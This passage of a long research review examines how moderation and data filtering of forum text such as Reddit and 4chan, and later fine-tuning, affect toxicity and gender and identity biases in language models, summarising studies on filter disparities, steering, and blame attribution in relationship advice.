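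To find out whom such filters affect, Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people in Common Crawl before and after filtering. Their samples contained about 128,000 mentions on average, and 21.5% of these were of women. The last column below is calculated from their counts for women and men of all origins.

| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed | Women's share afterwards |
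|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 21.5% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

The word list removed Western women almost twice as often as Western men, and Dolma's classifier removed them three times as often. But these filters deleted so little text that women's overall share barely changed. The quality classifier based on Reddit links had a much larger effect and raised women's share, so filtering does not always make women less visible. However, the study covers only people with entries in a public database, so it excludes sentences such as "my girlfriend called", which are far more typical of a dating forum.

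The harm filters may matter more for the roles in which women appear. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Removing these mentions might make a model sexualise women less, but it also leaves the model with less information about women in that occupation.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of these sentences, C4's word list had flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for people described as cisgender. These percentages do not show how likely an ordinary sentence about a woman is to be deleted, because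 every sentence in the set had already triggered a filter.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the students might have kept a smaller share of a random sample of flagged text. The students also wanted to remove some sentences that every filter had passed, including advertisements that treated sex workers as commodities. They wanted to keep other advertisements for sex work, because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. Choosing what to filter therefore involves the same kinds of disagreement as writing a forum's rules, but a developer's choice applies to text from every forum.

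### Slang and reclaimed slurs

One of the four filters in that audit was HateBERT, which Caselli and colleagues retrained on comments from banned subreddits. Text from those communities can therefore affect what later models learn from other forums.

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, tested a version of HateBERT on 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang, most of them from Reddit. It classified 31.16% of them as toxic, compared with 7.81% for Dolma's classifier. Both misclassified sentences with reclaimed slurs and with drag slang such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly). Without a comparable test on other harmless sentences, it is hard to tell how much of HateBERT's error rate is specific to queer slang. But a filter with this error rate would delete nearly a third of these sentences, removing evidence of how queer people talk about themselves.

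A developer could try to improve a filter by asking members of the groups concerned to rate posts. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group discussed and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders were more likely to see harm where members did not, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ people, but they more often missed harm to Asian people. Existing toxicity detectors agreed with members only 63.6% of the time on average, and adding the surrounding conversation reduced this to 59.6%. The posts and conversations were machine-written, so the figures for real forum comments could differ.

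Members of a group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Black, LGBTQ and female annotators judged tweets and other posts containing slurs that some members of their own groups have reclaimed. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study had only 21 completed sets of ratings and recruited people through organisations for AI researchers. Still, it suggests that no filter could match a community's view of these words, because its members don't share one. A forum's moderators have an easier task because they only need to decide what their own forum will allow.

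Using a more capable language model as the filter does not fully solve the problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on comments that people had labelled harmless. The model wrongly flagged comments more often when they contained offensive words, but about half of its mistakes involved comments with no offensive words. An older OpenAI model judged "Yes you are" toxic when shown without context. In a forum, a moderator could read the previous comment and see whether the reply was an insult or encouragement.

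### What a model loses when developers remove abuse

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 to test the effects of filtering. They removed documents whose toxicity scores exceeded a threshold, then lowered the threshold to remove more. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on three collections of examples, including one about social bias.

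Models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. Models trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, recognised it best. This is probably because a model needs examples of abuse to learn how insults differ from jokes, quotations and complaints about insults. HateBERT's success at detecting abuse supports this explanation.

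Toxicity filtering also made the models slightly worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Removing 24% of the documents lowered average performance by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that losing training text might be the cause, but their quality filter removed 27% of the documents and raised performance by 1.2%, so the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation.

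These models are small by current standards, and the study did not measure whether filtering weakened stereotypes. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants one model both to write civilly and to moderate a forum. Some researchers have responded by deliberately adding 4chan text to training data and discouraging abuse later. Another option is to train a chatbot on filtered text and a separate moderation model on less filtered text.

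### What is known about current training data

Forum posts and votes still shape open corpora. Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, includes Reddit posts as well as web pages. Corpora that use DataComp-LM's classifier depend on Reddit votes even if they contain no Reddit posts. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list DataComp-LM's data among the prominent datasets that rely on quality classifiers, so this indirect influence still mattered in 2026.

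Companies can also buy access to Reddit's posts. Reddit announced licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and said that year that its partners must respect users' deletions and Reddit's own removals under its site-wide policy. In principle, licensed data should contain fewer removed comments than old archives that copied comments before moderators acted. But Reddit has not published the full contracts, so it is unclear whether a company must also delete a comment that volunteer moderators removed under a local rule, such as Dating Advice's rule against sexist remarks. It is also unclear what a company must do if an author deletes a post after the company has trained a model on it.

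Developers often disclose little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that descriptions of filtering became vaguer over time. Google published both filtered and unfiltered versions of C4, but in its Gemini report it said only that it removed harmful content according to its policies. Meta reported that it detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it, and used the information at a later stage. The reviewers found no mention of harm filtering during pretraining in the reports on Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or xAI's Grok-2.

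Their review covers reports up to 2024, so it does not show what developers have disclosed about newer models. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the training data of their leading models, so outsiders cannot count the Reddit comments in that data, check whether moderators had removed any of them, or measure which groups the companies' filters affected most.

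## What further training does to biases learned from forum text

Most people use language models that developers have trained further after pretraining, for instance to sort comments or to answer questions politely. The evidence suggests that this later training can make a model much more polite while leaving many of its associations in place, and that it can also add new biases. The moderation of a forum like The Red Pill may therefore still matter to people who use the finished model.

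### From a pretrained model to a classifier

Upstream bias is bias in a pretrained model's predictions, and downstream bias is bias in a task that the model later learns. Many researchers had warned that upstream bias would lead to downstream bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, for two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to recognise toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

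The researchers measured upstream bias by running a version of Kurita and colleagues' pronoun test and by scoring how negatively RoBERTa completed sentences about groups such as gay or Muslim people. They measured downstream bias by checking whether the occupation classifier correctly identified women's jobs less often than those of men in the same job, and whether the toxicity classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups.

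They then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. In some versions they added random noise to its word vectors. In others they used a debiasing method that estimates which directions in the vectors carry gender and subtracts them. They also fine-tuned versions that started from random weights, with no pretraining.

These changes greatly altered bias in the pretrained model but had little effect on bias in the classifier built from it. However strongly the researchers debiased the model, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even without pretraining, the classifier favoured men and women in much the same occupations as the ordinary version did (a correlation of 0.93).

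The fine-tuning data explained the downstream gaps better than upstream bias did. When the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was 10% higher, the classifier's success with women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A drop in upstream bias as large as the one the debiasing method produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this relative success. In the toxicity task, a 10% increase in the share of a group's mentions that were toxic was associated with 6.3% more false alarms, compared with 3.7% for a large increase in upstream negativity.

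Pretraining still made the bias hard to remove afterwards. When Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pattern of bias barely changed. When they deleted every mention of the identity terms from the toxicity data, the pretrained model still wrongly flagged much the same groups as before (a correlation of 0.93), whereas the old pattern disappeared in models without pretraining. The pretrained model even rated the single word "gay" as toxic. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had already learned this from insulting uses of the word on the web, so removing the word from the fine-tuning data did not remove the association.

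A forum's abusive language could therefore affect a later classifier even if the developer keeps it out of the fine-tuning data. But the experiment added noise to a model rather than comparing pretraining texts, so it did not test the effect of training on a better-moderated forum. Ali and colleagues varied the pretraining text and found that larger BERT models generally had less downstream bias, whichever corpus was used. Both studies tested classifiers, and a chatbot that writes its own sentences may retain more of what it learned in pretraining.

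### Adding 4chan text and then reducing toxicity

If later training can suppress abusive output, a developer might not need to filter abusive text out beforehand. Li and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They pretrained versions of it on C4, a web corpus that Google filtered with a word list, and added from 0% to 25% 4chan text in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so any harm could not come from having less of it. They trained each version twice with different random starting values.

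As expected, 4chan text made the models more toxic. The researchers had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which concerns 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts. They then used Perspective to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. With 10% 4chan text, the average score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

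The same models also became easier to detoxify. The proposed explanation depends on how a model stores concepts. While processing text, a model represents it internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in them. A model has more concepts to represent than it has numbers in each list, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and define it for each concept as

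entanglement = the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's direction

Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for medicine. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from medicine, so the model may write worse about illness. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, they would move only 0.1 units away from medicine.

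The researchers first studied entanglement in a tiny artificial model that had to fit 12 patterns into four numbers. When one pattern was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped heavily with others. The overlap fell sharply as they added more examples of it. They reasoned that because toxicity is rare in C4, its direction might also overlap with those of unrelated subjects.

For OLMo-1B, the researchers used probes instead of measuring entanglement directly. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether the text it is processing is toxic. The researchers trained one on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. On average, the probes were slightly more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on C4 alone. The larger difference was that the 4chan model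 had more heads from which a probe could detect toxicity very accurately. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on less filtered text recognise toxicity better.

To reduce toxicity, the researchers shifted the activations of the 30 best heads away from the toxic direction as the model wrote (steering). They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, ordinary instruction fine-tuning, and training on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The table gives average toxicity on ToxiGen and then on RealToxicityPrompts. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

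| Method | C4 only: toxicity | Loss | With 10% 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 | 2.71 |
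| Preference training | 38.9 / 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 2.73 |

Every method left the 4chan model less toxic than the C4 model. Weak steering is the most impressive because it cut toxicity by more than half with almost no increase in loss. Strong steering increased loss much more. A loss of 2.62 corresponds to uncertainty among about 14 equally likely words, and a loss of 3.23 to about 25.

The advantage also depends on the prompts. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model produced similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3).

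Steering worked best at 10% 4chan text. With more, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the C4 model. Preference training gave its best ToxiGen score at 15% and was less effective on both sets of prompts at 20%. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.1% at 10% and 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so none of these models did much better than chance.

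The result is a good reason not to assume that filtering abuse always produces a more polite chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about the dating forums. The researchers tested only one small type of model, and the best proportion of toxic text could be different for a larger one. They also compared 4chan with filtered web pages rather than with another forum on the same subject, so the two sources differed in far more than moderation.

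Most importantly, the researchers measured toxicity, not stereotypes. The Red Pill's members often express their views of women without slurs, so steering away from abusive wording might leave those views intact. Steering might also make a model mention the targets of abuse less often, which a toxicity score would not measure. The words closest to each model's toxic direction included insults but also names for groups, such as "Gay" in the C4 model and "Jews" in the 4chan model.

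### Biased associations in polite models

Chatbots trained to avoid offensive answers can still make biased associations. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied eight such models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. On standard tests, GPT-4 looked almost unbiased. When a question about two people did not give enough information to choose between them, it correctly said so 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

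The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, the psychology test that WEAT is also based on. They gave each model a list of words and had it pair each word with one of two groups. GPT-4, for example, paired all eight pleasant words, such as "wonderful", with "white", and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". It also paired five of seven scientific subjects with "boy" and five of seven arts and humanities subjects with "girl". Across the eight models, they found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

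The word test is artificial because it encourages a model to sort words by group, but Bai and colleagues also found bias in decisions. They had GPT-4 write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. The models showed less bias in decisions than in word associations, and they refused to make about a fifth of the decisions but never refused the word test.

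This supports the view that training against offensive answers can leave stereotypes in place. However, the researchers did not test the models before that training. Some associations could have weakened without disappearing, and others could have come from the training itself. The main tests date from spring 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

### Dating and relationship advice

Later tests have found gender bias in how newer models give advice. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) gives an example from xAI's Grok-4.

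In one example, a user whose date had suggested splitting the bill asked Grok for help stating a preference about the bill on future dates. When the user was a man, one of Grok's three answers recommended splitting and the other two assumed he would rather pay. When the user was a woman, all the answers assumed she wanted whoever had chosen the date to pay. The example is only an illustration, but it shows a conventional stereotype in advice that no toxicity filter would flag.

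Larger tests have found that models often judge men more harshly. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for an opinion. In one, the narrator has spent money meant for sugar to feed a couple's bees over the winter. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, two versions of each scenario, one narrated by a man with a girlfriend and the other by a woman with a boyfriend. Gemini 3 Pro then scored all the replies, including its own.

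In these intimate conflicts, all ten models put the full blame on men more often than on women. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90.2% of men and 67.9% of women, and the average gap was 23 percentage points. Replies to women also contained more sympathetic wording. In conflicts with strangers or colleagues, the gap was about six points. The individual figures are rough, because the scoring model agreed with human readers 78% of the time on which of two replies assigned more blame. However, a different scoring model gave similar gaps.

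Si and colleagues also compared versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after further training. The table shows how often each version put the full blame on the narrator.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Intimate conflicts: men / women | Public conflicts: men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 19.3% / 11.8% | 50.6% / 40.7% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 48.9% / 23.3% | 65.3% / 52.4% |
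| Trained to reason before answering | 71.5% / 33.1% | 55.5% / 48.7% |

In intimate conflicts, the gap in blame between men and women grew from 7.5 points in the pretrained version to 25.6 and 38.4 in the two trained versions. Part of this growth came from the trained versions blaming everyone more, but the ratio of men's blame to women's also rose, from about 1.6 to just over 2. The pretrained version had used more punitive words about women than about men, and further training reversed this. In public conflicts, the gap widened in one trained version and narrowed in the other. Further training therefore seems to have made the model harsher towards men specifically in relationships, though the evidence comes from one small model.

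The intimate scenarios change both partners' sex at once, so they cannot show whether models are harsher on men or more protective of women. To separate these effects, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge who is at fault in a quarrel. They made four versions of each post, covering every combination of a male or female poster and a male or female other party. Four models then judged whether the poster was to blame.

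Changing one person's sex altered 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. The other party's sex mattered more than the poster's. Making the poster a woman reduced the poster's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, while making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models labelled him blameless when the partner was a boyfriend and at fault when the partner was a girlfriend.

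Such a change also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, which could affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without romantic conflicts. The effect of the other party being female shrank but remained significant in all four models.

Nobody has traced these results to Dating Advice or any other training text, although the Dating Advice model did associate words such as "abusive" and "unreliable" with men. The differences between models are also hard to explain by shared web text alone. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten recent models whether it would be acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for a woman and 6.10 for a man. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1, and DeepSeek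 V4-Flash always answered 7.

The models also differed when they guessed the gender of the child who had written a sentence. Mistral Small 4 contradicted the stereotype more often for "masculine" sentences, for instance by attributing one about an action figure to a girl, while Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted it more often for "feminine" ones. Their developers probably pretrain on much of the same public text, so later training could plausibly explain the differences, but they do not publish enough about either stage to confirm this.

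### Training on what a community accepts

Later training can also bring in a forum's norms directly if it uses the forum's votes as preference data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, pairs two replies to the same Reddit post and treats the one voters favoured as better.

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose a way to create such pairs for communities where nobody has labelled any. Their program converts each reply that a community has accepted into a list of numbers, so that similar replies are close together. For a new post, it finds the most similar earlier posts and checks how closely a candidate reply resembles the replies that those posts received. In simplified form, the score is

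score = log [(1/k) Σ exp(−d² / 2σ²)]

where k is the number of earlier replies, d is the candidate's distance from each of them, and σ controls how quickly the influence of a distant reply fades. The candidate with the higher score counts as the better answer, and the model learns to prefer it.

In seven subreddits, this score identified the reply that voters preferred between 57% and 72% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a model trained on actual votes was right 65% to 80% of the time. The researchers also used the method to train models for eating disorder support communities and for Russian-language groups that document a conflict. On posts from eating disorder forums, language models acting as judges chose the new model's replies over those of an ordinary fine-tuned model in 57.6% of comparisons.

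Moderation would directly influence a model trained this way, because removed replies would not count as accepted. In Dating Advice, deleting insults would make an insulting reply less typical and so lower its score. In The Red Pill, contemptuous advice about women would resemble many accepted replies and score well. A polite stereotype could score well in either forum if members repeated it often enough.

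Gerard and Volkova warn that their method reproduces harmful norms and misinformation and is unsuitable for training general-purpose models. It also learns nothing from people who left a community or never felt able to post, and users could manipulate it by coordinating their votes.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a community's posts can strongly affect how a model writes about outsiders. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024). Models with preference training tended to be less hostile about "them" than models with only pretraining, although the researchers had to prompt the two kinds differently.

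They then fine-tuned several older models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a negative sentence were 1.8 times as high for "They are" as for "We are" before fine-tuning, and 6.5 times as high afterwards. One model completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and another with "just as despicable as Trump supporters".

Hu and colleagues also tested whether removing text before fine-tuning could prevent this, using the smallest version of GPT-2. When they deleted all negative sentences about "them" and all positive sentences about "us", fine-tuning left the model about as biased as before, or less so. Deleting only half of these sentences made little difference. The result is encouraging for thorough filtering, but the researchers removed the same kind of sentence that their test measures. Forum moderators would catch only some hostile remarks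 and would have no reason to delete members' praise for their own side.
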